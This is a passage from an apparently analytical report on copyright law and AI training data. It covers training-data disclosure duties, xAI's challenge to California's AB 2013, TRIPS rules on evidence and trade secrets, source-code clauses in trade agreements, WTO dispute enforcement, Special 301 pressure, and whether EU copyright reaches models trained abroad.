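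Even a complete summary would leave gaps. The AI Office will check whether developers have filled in the form correctly, but not whether they used a particular work. Kochetkov points out that the summary is copyright owners' only routine source of information about a training collection, yet its contents suit a regulator better than an author. Buick (2025) argues in *Copyright and AI training data* that disclosure helps owners only as far as the underlying law gives them rights to enforce. A novelist who learned that a developer in Japan had trained on her book, for example, would usually have no claim, because Japan's exception permits the copying.

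### California's law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted material. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. Like the EU's form, the law does not require a list of individual works.

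xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the trade secret claim was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled". According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified its own precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI came closer to success on free speech.

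xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, gave 22 July 2026 as the deadline for outside briefs in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* and expected a decision later in the year. A better-drafted complaint could still succeed, since the March order depended heavily on what xAI had failed to plead.

### Itemised lists and presumptions of use

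A list of the works used in training would show authors directly whether theirs were included, but it is hard to produce. Buick notes that material scraped from the web often has missing or wrong titles and authors' names, and that correcting them could cost enough to drive out smaller developers. Publishing the whole dataset would avoid the need for a list but would also give everyone free copies of the works. Some developers reportedly keep no internal records of their training data, for fear that a court would use them as evidence.

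Several proposals would deal with missing records by shifting the burden of proof. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2024 and again in 2025, would let a copyright owner obtain a subpoena for a developer's training records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would presume that a developer had used a work once some sign, such as a model's output, made this plausible. The European Parliament's March 2026 resolution goes further. Wolters Kluwer describes its proposal as a rebuttable presumption of *infringement* against developers that fail to meet EU transparency requirements.

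A developer that is presumed to have used a work can still argue that an exception or a licence covered the copying. If the law presumes infringement, the developer must prove one of these defences or prove that it never used the work.

### What the copyright treaties say about evidence

The three copyright treaties neither require nor forbid countries to make developers disclose what they trained on. A transparency duty does not limit authors' exclusive rights, so it does not have to pass the three-step test. It is not a formality either, because it requires action from the developer rather than the author. It can also help a country defend an opt-out exception, by making ignored opt-outs easier to detect.

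Part III of TRIPS, on enforcement, gives disclosure some support. Article 41 requires members to make effective action against infringement possible. Under Article 43(1), courts must be able to order a party to produce evidence in its control, once the other side has presented "reasonably available evidence" for its claim and specified what it needs. An author who suspects a developer but has no evidence may not meet this test. A public summary of training data could supply the initial evidence, and the court could then order the developer to produce the rest under confidentiality. But Article 43 applies only once a lawsuit has begun, so it is hard to read a general duty of publication into it.

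TRIPS also contains a precedent for presumptions that favour owners. When a product is identical to one made by a patented process, Article 34 requires courts, in certain situations, to presume that the defendant used that process. One such situation is when the defendant probably used the process but the patent owner cannot confirm this with reasonable effort. An author trying to discover how a developer built a model is in much the same position. TRIPS does not require a similar presumption for copyright, but countries are free to adopt one.

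Article 43(2) is even closer to the American bill. It lets members authorise courts to decide a case on the information before them, including the complainant's allegations, if the other side withholds necessary information without good reason. The court must first give both parties an opportunity to be heard.

This support has limits. Article 42 entitles every party to present relevant evidence, so a presumption that the developer could not rebut would probably breach it. Article 41 also requires safeguards against abuse and forbids members to apply enforcement procedures in ways that create barriers to legitimate trade. A law that presumed a developer had used every existing book because it left one item on a form blank would be open to challenge on both grounds. The French approach is safer in that it requires some sign that the developer used the particular work, and the American one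 in that the developer can avoid the presumption by handing over its records.

A presumption must also benefit foreign authors. A footnote to Article 3 of TRIPS extends national treatment to the enforcement of rights, so a country could not reserve the presumption for its own nationals. Limiting it to registered works would again raise the question of formalities, though less sharply than a register of opt-outs does, because an author who had not registered could still sue and prove the copying in the ordinary way. American law already treats an early registration certificate as evidence that a copyright is valid, for both foreign and domestic works, and no WTO panel has ruled on the practice.

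Foreign developers have a weaker objection. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the European Parliament's proposal raises an issue under Article 3 of TRIPS, but that article covers how countries protect foreigners' intellectual property, and a developer defending against a copyright claim is not seeking such protection. The developer would have a better argument under the WTO's agreement on services if the proposed presumption treated foreign AI services worse than domestic ones in a sector that the country had agreed to open.

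### Trade secrets under TRIPS

Article 39 of TRIPS requires members to protect undisclosed information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it that way. Information can be secret as a whole even if people know its parts, because the article also covers the "precise configuration and assembly of its components". A developer's list of ten million published works could therefore qualify. Competitors may not know which works the developer chose, and the choice can affect how well a model performs.

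A training-data list's status as a trade secret does not by itself prevent a government from requiring its publication. Article 39(2) of TRIPS lets companies stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples, and a company that publishes a list because the law requires it has suffered neither. Only paragraph 3 of Article 39 deals with information that companies must give to governments, and it covers test data for new medicines and farm chemicals. Governments may disclose even that data where necessary to protect the public. The drafters evidently considered regulators and chose to restrict them only in those two industries.

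A developer could reply that a right to stop others from revealing a secret is worthless if the state can order its publication. The argument is serious where a law destroys a valuable secret for little benefit, and a panel might be unwilling to let a country deprive Article 39 of its effect. It is less convincing for a list of training works, since the people asking for the list own the works on it. CAIDP makes a similar complaint about xAI, which claims trade secret protection for facts about material it obtained from others. A tribunal might also want more detail about exactly what competitors would learn than xAI gave the Californian court.

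A country could reduce the risk by requiring developers to deposit the list with a regulator, rather than publish it, and to answer queries about individual works. Authors would learn whether a developer had used their books, while competitors would find it much harder to reconstruct the collection. Buick describes a comparable idea called gated access, under which people with verified credentials can ask to see parts of a dataset, but warns that it would be expensive to run. A lookup service would also need a reliable way to match works, because a search by title would miss a scraped copy that had lost its title.

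### Bans on demanding source code

Software companies have long feared that governments would demand their source code as a condition of entering a market and pass it to local rivals. Many recent trade agreements prohibit such demands, but the wording varies considerably across agreements such as the CPTPP (a trade pact among Pacific countries that the United Kingdom has also joined), the USMCA (between the United States, Mexico and Canada), and the US–Japan and EU–UK agreements.

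| Agreement | What a government may not demand | When the ban applies | Main exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code | As a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using mass-market software | Commercial contracts; changes to code needed to comply with the law; patent matters |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | As a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software | Specific investigations and court proceedings, with safeguards against disclosure |
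| US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement, Article 17 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Same as the USMCA | Same as the USMCA |
| EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, Article 207 | Source code | Whenever a government requires it | Courts; competition and online safety regulators; protection and enforcement of intellectual property |

None of these agreements defines source code, so a tribunal would use the ordinary meaning, which is the instructions that programmers write and a computer executes or translates. A list of novels contains no instructions. The clauses protect the source code *of software*, and training a model on a novel does not turn the novel into code. A developer might argue that training data is to a model what source code is to a program, since each is the raw material of the finished product. That comparison fairly describes how companies build models, but the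 treaties' wording is too narrow to support it.

The two American agreements define an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. A list of works describes no steps, so it is not an algorithm either. A law that made developers reveal how their software filters web pages, or how many times it shows each kind of text to the model, might well require them to disclose a sequence of steps written into their code. The EU's form largely avoids this problem because it asks for a general description of crawlers' behaviour and does not require what the Commission calls the exact mix of data sources.

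The source-code clause in the EU–UK agreement applies most widely because it isn't limited to disclosure required as a condition of selling or using the software. It is also the easiest to reconcile with a transparency duty, because it makes an exception for the protection and enforcement of intellectual property. Britain could rely on that exception if it required a French developer to disclose some of its code to a regulator to enforce copyright.

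The WTO has no source-code clause. A group of members has negotiated an agreement on electronic commerce, with more than ninety participants in the talks according to Wolters Kluwer. Earlier drafts included proposals on source code, but the United States withdrew its support for them in October 2023, and the negotiators' July 2024 text has no such clause. A country outside the regional and bilateral agreements therefore has to consider only the trade secret rules in TRIPS.

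### One disclosure law under two agreements

Suppose Canada, which belongs to both the USMCA and the CPTPP, passed a law requiring any company that offers a generative model there to publish the title, author and web address of every work it trained on. The company would also have to publish a step-by-step account of how its software selected those works, and give that software's code to a regulator investigating a complaint. An American developer objects under the USMCA, and a Japanese developer's government objects under the CPTPP.

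The list of works passes under both agreements, because it is neither source code nor an algorithm.

The step-by-step account causes no difficulty under the CPTPP, which does not mention algorithms. Under the USMCA, Canada would probably have to concede that it was demanding an algorithm expressed in source code. The exception for investigations would not help, because the law requires developers to publish the account. Canada's best defence would be that the clause forbids such a demand only as a condition for distributing or using "that software" or a product containing it. The developer offers Canadians a model but keeps the selection software on its own servers. This defence fits the wording, but it would fail for a developer that ran the selection software in Canada. A panel might also hesitate to accept it, because it would let governments demand the code of almost any tool companies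 use to make their products.

The regulator's access to the code is lawful under both agreements. The USMCA expressly allows it for a specific investigation, provided that Canada protects the code against unauthorised disclosure. The CPTPP has no equivalent exception, but its ban covers only mass-market software, so it does not apply to a developer's in-house selection tools.

Canada could remove most of the risk under the source-code clauses by dropping the step-by-step account. Authors would lose little, because knowing which works a developer copied matters much more to them than knowing how its software chose those works.

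## Enforcement: WTO disputes, trade pressure and national courts

An American novelist who thinks that Japan's training exception breaches TRIPS cannot take Japan to the WTO, because only governments can bring disputes there. She could sue a developer in a Japanese court, or ask her own government to file a WTO complaint or press Japan in trade talks. No WTO panel has ruled on AI training, so the best guide to what a complaint could achieve is the music case of 2000, which the United States lost without repealing the exemption at issue.

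### The stages of a WTO dispute

A government starts a WTO complaint by requesting consultations. If the talks fail, it can ask for a panel, and either side may appeal the panel's report on points of law. Once the WTO's members adopt the report, the loser has a "reasonable period of time" to change its law. If it misses the deadline, the two sides can negotiate compensation. If they cannot agree, the winner may ask to retaliate by suspending some of its obligations to the loser, such as limits on tariffs. The retaliation must match the harm to the winner, and arbitrators settle any dispute over the amount.

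The dates below come from *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*, a history of the music case by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade policy.

| Stage | Date in the music case |
|---|---|
| Consultations | March 1999 |
| Panel established | May 1999 |
| Panel report | June 2000 |
| Adoption by WTO members | July 2000 |
| Deadline for changing the law | July 2001, later extended to the end of the year at the latest |
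| Arbitrators' valuation of the loss | November 2001 |
| European request to retaliate | January 2002 |

Almost three years passed between consultations and the request to retaliate, long enough for an AI developer to train several generations of models.

### Appeals without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body has not functioned since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017 (Lari-Williams, 2026, *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*). A losing government can still appeal, but nobody can hear the case, so the members cannot adopt the panel's report and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". In December 2025, a proposal to fill the vacancies came up for the ninety-third time, and the United States again refused to support it (USTR, 2025, *Statements by the United States*).

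In April 2020 some WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in which arbitrators hear appeals. It has 61 members, including the EU, China, Japan and Singapore, but not the United States or India. It covers only disputes between its members. An EU complaint about Singapore's exception could therefore go through an appeal to a binding result. If the EU won a complaint about American fair use, the United States could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Any country that lost to the United States could do the same.

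The EU has already used the arrangement in a TRIPS dispute. It complained that Chinese courts were ordering patent owners not to sue in other countries. The panel sided with China, but in July 2025 the MPIA arbitrators reversed its finding. They held that TRIPS implies a duty not to frustrate the protection of intellectual property in other members' territories. USTR objected that the arbitrators had relied on Articles 7 and 8, the agreement's objectives and principles, and had borrowed their reading from an earlier panel without explaining why it was persuasive. Copyright scholars cite the same two articles in favour of a looser three-step test. Here the arbitrators used them to extend a country's duties, so arguments based on the purpose of TRIPS will not always favour the government defending its law.

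### The price of the music exemption

In 2001 the EC and the United States asked three arbitrators to value the annual loss to Europe from the business exemption. The EC claimed $25,486,974, and the United States put the figure between $446,000 and $733,000. The arbitrators set it at €1,219,900, or about $1.1 million.

As it had before the panel, the EC assumed that every exempted business playing the radio would otherwise pay. The United States replied that collecting societies would never find it worthwhile to track down and license a small bar in rural Kansas. The arbitrators accepted this argument and counted only the royalties that Europeans could reasonably expect to receive. They largely followed the method the United States had used before the panel. They started with what ASCAP and BMI had paid Europeans between 1996 and 1998, and adjusted the result for economic growth. They used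 the amounts the societies paid out after deducting costs, which were smaller than the amounts collected.

The arbitrators had trouble getting evidence. BMI offered figures on condition that its lawyers could check any document before publication, but the arbitrators refused this condition. Both societies later sent information, but too late to use without delaying the award. The arbitrators also left out indirect harm, such as lost income from recorded music. The EC had itself suggested this because nobody had the data.

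The panel had counted potential income when it decided that the exemption breached TRIPS. The arbitrators saw no contradiction with their own approach, because their task was to estimate what Europeans would actually gain if the United States complied. Copyright owners' potential income can therefore be used to show a breach, but the resulting loss is calculated only from income they would probably have earned.

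In February 2002 the United States and the EU suspended arbitration over the EU's request to retaliate while they negotiated. In 2003 they notified the WTO of a temporary arrangement. The United States paid $3.3 million, exactly three years' losses at the arbitrators' rate, into a fund for activities that served music copyright holders in general, such as awareness campaigns and work against piracy. The arrangement ended in December 2004, and USTR still lists the case as pending. In December 2025 the United States filed another status report and promised to keep conferring with the EU and Congress.

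At the 2001 rate, European losses since the arrangement ended total about $24 million. That is a small sum for either economy, so Congress has little reason to upset the owners of bars and restaurants.

### What a complaint about AI training could achieve

The losses from an open training exception could be much larger, because it covers nearly every kind of work, but they would also be harder to prove. The music arbitrators could look at payments from the years before Congress widened the exemption. Japan has no comparable record, because it adopted its exception in 2018, before there was much of a market for licences to train generative models. Arbitrators would have to estimate what developers in Japan would pay under a different law, perhaps from licences sold elsewhere. WTO arbitrators made this kind of estimate when an EU ban on hormone-treated beef left no figures for lawful trade.

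Suppose developers in one country copy a million European books a year, and a training licence elsewhere costs $100 per book. The EC's method would give an annual loss of $100 million. If publishers could realistically license only 50,000 of those books, and collection costs took 10 per cent of the fees, the music arbitrators' method would give $4.5 million.

Sales lost to AI-generated books would be even harder to include. The arbitrators left out indirect harm in the music case, but said this depended on the facts of that case. Another tribunal could therefore count it, but a complainant would need better figures than the EC had. Much of the evidence showing which works developers copied would be privately held, as much of the evidence was in the music case.

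A government can bring a complaint without proving an economic loss. But the music arbitrators noted that an interest in seeing other members obey the rules does not automatically entitle a government to retaliate, so a complainant could win a ruling and have little means of enforcing it. The ruling would also not affect models that developers had already trained, because WTO remedies are meant to make a country's law comply with the rules in the future.

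The governments most able to bring such a case have reasons to avoid it. If the EU persuaded a panel that free training conflicts with normal exploitation, publishers would cite the ruling against the EU's own exception. The EU could point to its opt-out, but that defence might fail. The United States would be in a more awkward position if it challenged India's proposed statutory licence, because copyright owners would be paid under that licence for training that some American judges have allowed without payment. Britain has less to lose, since it has no exception for commercial training. Wolters Kluwer asks whether a WTO dispute is now only a matter of time, but these incentives suggest that governments could take a long time to bring one.

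### Complaints without a breach

Governments may also be able to bring non-violation complaints under TRIPS. In such a complaint, a government argues that another country's measure deprives it of benefits it expected from a treaty, even though the measure breaks no rule. WTO members had barred these complaints under TRIPS since 1995, but they failed to renew the moratorium at their conference in Yaoundé in March 2026.

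Commentators disagree about whether WTO members can file non-violation and situation complaints under TRIPS now that the moratorium has lapsed. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, thinks they can, but would find the complaints very hard to win. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026), in *Pending the Moratorium*, argue that the lapse does not allow this. IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) doubts there will be a flood of complaints.

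The change probably matters little for training exceptions. The United States and Switzerland, which support these complaints, accept that nobody could use them against a measure that a TRIPS exception covers. A training law that passed the three-step test would therefore be safe, and a government could bring an ordinary complaint against one that failed. Gervais thinks the rules on enforcement are a likelier target. A government might, for example, complain that another country has opt-outs in its law but does nothing when developers ignore them. He expects the main effect to be extra leverage in bilateral talks.

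### Special 301 and Section 301

The United States also puts pressure on other countries through its own trade law, outside the WTO system. In the annual Special 301 review, USTR assesses how well US trading partners protect intellectual property and places the worst on a Watch List, a Priority Watch List or, in the most serious cases, a list of Priority Foreign Countries. A Priority Foreign Country may face an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which can lead to tariffs. American law allows USTR to criticise a country even if it complies with TRIPS, so the United States can push for more protection than the treaties require.

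WTO rules bar a member from retaliating based on its own finding that another member has breached a WTO agreement. A country that faced US tariffs over its AI training law could complain on that ground, but if it won, the United States could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) briefly addresses AI, stating that the United States supports "legal frameworks for AI development that ensure copyrights are respected" and voluntary licensing. The report places India on the Priority Watch List for many reasons, and notes that both copyright owners and technology companies have deep concerns about India's proposed training licence. USTR promises to follow the proposal closely but does not call it a breach of any treaty. It added the EU to the Watch List, mainly over medicines, protected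 food names and digital copyright, and is monitoring how the AI Act affects copyright and trade secrets.

In 2026, USTR did not use its strongest lists against open exceptions for AI training. Japan and Singapore have such exceptions but are not among the 26 trading partners on the lists. USTR did name Vietnam a Priority Foreign Country, the first in thirteen years, but on grounds such as piracy, counterfeiting and unlicensed software.

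American industries want different things from USTR's Special 301 review. The copyright industries' alliance, IIPA (2026), asked USTR to act on foreign laws that prevent copyright owners from fully exercising their rights. The Copyright Alliance argues that broad training exceptions breach Berne and TRIPS even when they require lawful access, because developers can scrape pirated copies from public websites. RIAA's *USTR Special 301 Report Upholds Intellectual Property as US Trade Priority* welcomed the 2026 report as a warning about exceptions for text and data mining, although the report's passage on AI does not mention such exceptions.

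Technology companies have lobbied for the opposite. *2026 Special 301 Comments* (2026), from the industry trade association CCIA, defends copyright exceptions as vital safeguards and warns that restricting lawful access to data could discourage investment in AI. In May, CCIA's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went further and asked the government to promote exceptions for text and data mining abroad. KEI's *Request to testify, USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Review* (2026) says USTR relies on an outdated assumption that America benefits from opposing exceptions.

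Complete Music Update (2026) says it might be "slightly hypocritical" for American officials to oppose foreign exceptions while AI companies rely on fair use at home. By September the US government's message had changed. CNA's *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work* (2026) reports that the United States asked the G20 to develop rules on how AI companies use copyrighted material. A country planning a training exception could now cite American support as easily as American opposition.

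### Trade agreements as leverage

The Trump administration has also negotiated Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. USTR lists deals with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. Its descriptions of the Argentine, Ecuadorian and Indonesian agreements include copyright commitments on familiar matters. Indonesia, for example, agreed to criminalise recording films in cinemas, act against devices that break copy protection, and protect some works for seventy years from publication. None of the commitments USTR describes concerns AI training.

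The agreements still show how the United States could turn a complaint about training into an obligation. Argentina and Ecuador promised to address many of the problems identified in earlier Special 301 reports, and USTR moved Argentina to a milder list after it signed. Vietnam made too little progress in similar negotiations, and USTR named it a Priority Foreign Country. If USTR began to list training exceptions as a problem, it could demand changes to them in the same way. It could also ask a country to adopt an exception. India is the most important case to follow, because USTR intends to raise intellectual property in talks on a bilateral trade agreement while India is still deciding on its training licence.

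A commitment in one of these agreements that explicitly covered AI training would bind a country more tightly than the three-step test does. The other party would need to show only that the country had broken its commitment, not that an exception conflicts with normal exploitation.

### The test in national courts

Authors and publishers can sue in national courts without a government's help, but not all of those courts apply the three-step test. Courts in the EU do, because EU legislation contains it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that private parties cannot rely directly on TRIPS, so a German publisher would cite the test in the EU's copyright directives instead. If the publisher wins, it can get an injunction and damages, which the WTO cannot award to it.

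The test can only weaken an EU developer's legal position. Alexander Bibi of Pinsent Masons explains that EU law has a closed list of exceptions, and that only the one for text and data mining is a suitable basis for AI training. A judge who finds that training fails the test cannot create another exception to allow it.

In many other countries, judges use treaties to help interpret unclear statutes. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court did this in the ETH library case, when it checked the copying exception against the three-step test. Judges in Japan could readily use the test to interpret the clause on unreasonable prejudice in that country's exception. Singapore's exception has no such clause, so a judge who found that a developer had met all its detailed conditions would have little left to interpret, even if the exception breached TRIPS.

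American courts hardly use the three-step test in fair use cases. Congress has barred private parties from challenging American law as inconsistent with the WTO agreements, and the Berne Convention has no direct force in American courts either. Judges do try to read statutes consistently with treaties, but Section 107 of the Copyright Act, the fair use provision, sets out its own four factors. Wolters Kluwer reported more than fifty pending American cases in March 2026 and describes the litigation as depending entirely on that section. An American court could therefore allow training that fails the three-step test without considering the test. The author's only recourse under the treaties would be a complaint by a foreign government, so American authors could hardly rely on their own government to bring one.

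### Work at the TRIPS Council and WIPO

Governments could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on what the test means for AI. Wolters Kluwer wants the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement, to open a work programme on AI and copyright exceptions before a panel has to decide the question. The Council does not seem close to doing so. AI training is not among the main topics listed for its April meeting in Bahamas Trade Info's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026), or for its November meeting in WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

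Colombia came closest to a proposal, suggesting that members make the technical information in patents public and permit AI training on it. According to Newswings' *WTO Members explore technology transfer case studies, patent information, trade-related IP data*, the discussion could later expand to copyrighted works. Patents are an easier place to start because inventors must publish their inventions to get one.

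WIPO has been more active, but mainly in discussion and technical work. Its *Global Forum on IP and AI* (2026), held in November, covered legal and policy questions across all of intellectual property. Through a separate project, the AI Infrastructure Interchange, WIPO is studying how to record who owns a work and what uses they permit. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *WIPO’s AIII Meeting*, describes its role as helping with technical cooperation, not setting legal rules. Such cooperation could make opt-outs and payments work better. WIPO's copyright committee, where governments normally negotiate new copyright treaties, has not produced one on AI training.

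## Training abroad: how far national rules reach and whether developers move

Even if a court accepts an author's reading of a national law on AI training, the author can lose the case because the developer trained its model in another country. Under the principle of territoriality, each country's copyright law governs only acts done within that country. A developer can therefore train a model in a country where the copying needs no licence, then sell access to it in a country where the copying would have needed one.

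### Which country's law applies

*Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (Poesen, 2025) explains how EU courts reach this result. Under Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation, which determines the law for civil wrongs, a court applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. It then asks whether the copying took place there. If a German photographer claims protection under German law for pictures that a developer downloaded to a server in Texas, the court will apply German law and find that nobody infringed it. The photographer may have a claim under American law, but the developer can then rely on fair use.

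Suing in a different court makes little difference. Courts in many countries can hear claims about copying abroad, particularly against a local company, but they generally apply the law of the country where the copying took place.

Training involves several acts of copying, and Poesen would decide separately which country's law applies to each one. A developer could try to exploit this by moving only the stage that carries the most legal risk. Collecting works is much easier to move than training. A collection of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four characters each, takes up about 60 terabytes and fits on a few large hard drives, while training may need tens of thousands of specialised chips. But sending the collection to the training site normally creates another stored copy, which falls under the law there. Singapore's exception also restricts sharing the copies, so it would not suit a company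 that wanted to collect works there for others to train on.

### How Getty lost its training claim

Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in England for using Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI replied that the training had taken place on Amazon's computers in the United States. In December 2023 the High Court allowed the claim to go to trial because some evidence suggested that work had been done in Britain. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025, having found no evidence that the training took place in the country, so the court never decided whether the copying would have infringed British copyright. Britain's permission rule gave Getty no remedy for the training, even though the developer had its headquarters there. Getty had also sued in the United States, where fair use would be an issue.

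Copyright law has long dealt with copying abroad by stopping the copies at the border. British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, even if its maker broke no law abroad. Article 16 of the Berne Convention similarly requires countries to make infringing copies liable to seizure, including copies from a country that does not protect the work. These rules work for pirated books because the book that crosses the border is itself a copy. Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on the British rule and failed because the court held that the model's weights were not a copy of the company's photographs.

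### Foreign training before the EU's Court of Justice

*Like Company v Google* raised the same problem. Guadamuz reports that Advocate General Szpunar asked Google at the hearing where the training took place, because that country's law would apply under the Rome II Regulation. Google argued that Hungarian law could not apply to training done outside Hungary.

Szpunar's opinion discusses protection against training outside the EU, but only among the hypothetical questions he advises the Court not to answer. If the Court follows his advice, copyright owners will have to wait for another case to learn whether EU copyright law can ever cover foreign training.

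The chatbot's answers are different because users receive them in the EU. Szpunar thinks the EU's press publishers' right can apply to them without breaching territoriality. According to the CJEU's press release, he would hold the provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. A company that trained its model in California could therefore be liable for an answer it delivers in Budapest. This would help a publisher whose article the chatbot repeats in recognisable form, but not one that objects only to training on its articles without payment.

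### Recital 106 of the AI Act

Governments can also try to close the gap by attaching conditions to the sale of models. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory explanation, states that companies should do so "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training takes place. *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a 2024 blog post by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, quotes the recital's reason that no developer should gain a competitive advantage in the EU from laxer copyright rules elsewhere.

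The recital's legal force is doubtful. Scannell points out in *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions* that recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone, and that Article 53 itself does not mention training abroad. A developer could argue that it needs a policy only for situations where EU copyright law applies, which would exclude training in Japan or Singapore.

Suppose a developer in Singapore trains on a picture whose French owner has validly opted out, and then offers the model in France. The result depends on how a court reads the Act.

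| Reading of Article 53(1)(c) | Position of the developer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy need only cover copying that EU copyright law governs | Has complied, if it has such a policy | None for this picture |
| The policy must respect EU opt-outs wherever training takes place | Has breached the AI Act, but not copyright | The AI Office can impose a fine |
| EU copyright law itself applies to the foreign training | Has breached both | The owner can also sue for infringement |

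Poesen reports that several scholars, including Alexander Peukert and Eleonora Rosati, support applying EU copyright law to models trained abroad. Their main argument is that a duty to have a policy would be meaningless if the developer did not also have to comply with the law the policy describes. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on The IPKat, argues that the duty applies wherever the training took place and denies that this makes it extraterritorial. One defence of that view is that the EU is regulating a product on its own market, as it does with imported toys.

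Poesen disagrees and considers the Article's text perfectly clear. He thinks a duty to have a policy does not change the territorial scope of copyright. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, also stresses that copyright subjects training to the law of the place where it occurs, while the AI Act attempts to reach training outside the EU. Milejska (2026) finds that this conflict leaves developers outside the EU uncertain about their position.

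The reading in the middle row of the table seems the best compromise. It gives the recital some effect without requiring a court to find that a regulation on AI safety implicitly extended every EU author's reproduction right to the rest of the world. But the AI Office would be fining companies partly based on a recital, which a developer could challenge, and the photographer would receive no compensation.

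Lawyers have also suggested that courts apply the law of the country where the server holding the original material is, or where the developer is resident. Poesen notes that people could manipulate both rules, since owners can move their files and developers their headquarters. He is more hopeful about a rule based on where the infringement has its effects, or one that lets judges weigh several connections, such as the developer's home and the place of the damage. These rules would be harder to manipulate, but their results would be harder to predict because a popular model has effects almost everywhere. France's advisory council on copyright has asked two experts to study which law should apply to models marketed in the EU, according to ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models*.

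### The European Parliament's resolution

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71 for a resolution that would settle whether EU copyright law covers AI models trained abroad. According to Wolters Kluwer, it proposes that the law apply to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. Its proposals for compulsory payment, a presumption of infringement and a register at the EU's intellectual property office would therefore extend to models trained abroad.

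The effect of the other proposals depends on the worldwide reach, because a developer that trained in Texas could otherwise answer a claim for payment by showing that it had copied nothing in the EU. The worldwide reach would require that developer to account to an office in Spain for works it had copied lawfully under American law.

Accounts of the presumption differ. *Copyright and wrong*, a conference presentation on the parliamentary report behind the resolution, describes it as a presumption that the developer trained on protected works. That presumption would settle only a question of fact, and the developer could still argue that EU law did not govern the training. If the law presumed infringement and also applied to training abroad, the developer would lose that argument too. The presentation also lists a mechanism for recovering costs, which would make it less risky for an individual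 author to bring a claim.

The resolution supports its demands with figures on the size of the creative industries, which account for about 4 per cent of the EU's value added and eight million jobs. These figures show how much is at stake, but they don't measure how much income copyright owners have lost to training, inside or outside the EU.

The resolution is not binding. It is addressed to the European Commission, which would have to propose a law before the Parliament and the member states' governments could adopt one. Until then, a developer outside the EU has to deal only with the existing AI Act and its disputed recital.

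### Would a market rule breach WTO law?

Wolters Kluwer objects to the Parliament's proposal on the basis of Article 3 of TRIPS, the rule on national treatment. This objection does not help a foreign developer, because the article protects foreigners who own intellectual property, not those whom owners are suing. The proposal would give foreign owners more protection if it included them. For example, an American novelist could claim under EU law for training in California that American courts might excuse as fair use. Article 3 would become a serious problem only if the EU reserved the payments or the presumption for European authors.

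The copyright treaties do not clearly prohibit such a rule either. Article 1.1 of TRIPS allows members to give more protection than the agreement requires, provided the extra protection does not contravene it. Berne leaves the extent of protection to the law of the country where the author claims it, and does not expressly require the copying to have taken place there.

Developers' governments have a better argument under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), another WTO agreement. Article XVII requires a member to treat foreign services and their suppliers no less favourably than its own, but only in sectors that it has agreed to open. The EU has made broad commitments on computer services but none on audiovisual services, which it has long kept out of trade deals to protect European film and television. The United States would probably classify a chatbot as a computer service,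 while the EU might classify a video generator as an audiovisual one. The list of sectors that most WTO members used for their commitments dates from 1991, so it doesn't specify how to classify either product.

A complainant would then have to show less favourable treatment. The proposed rule would apply equally to a French company that trained in Texas but would probably affect American and Chinese developers more, because they do more of their training outside the EU. GATS covers laws that treat everyone alike on paper if they shift the conditions of competition in favour of domestic companies. The EU could reply that developers who train in Europe already have to obey its copyright law, so the rule would remove an advantage of training abroad without giving Europeans a new one. A footnote to Article XVII also states that members need not compensate for disadvantages that result from a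 supplier's foreign character. The EU could argue that having to comply with two sets of laws is such a disadvantage.

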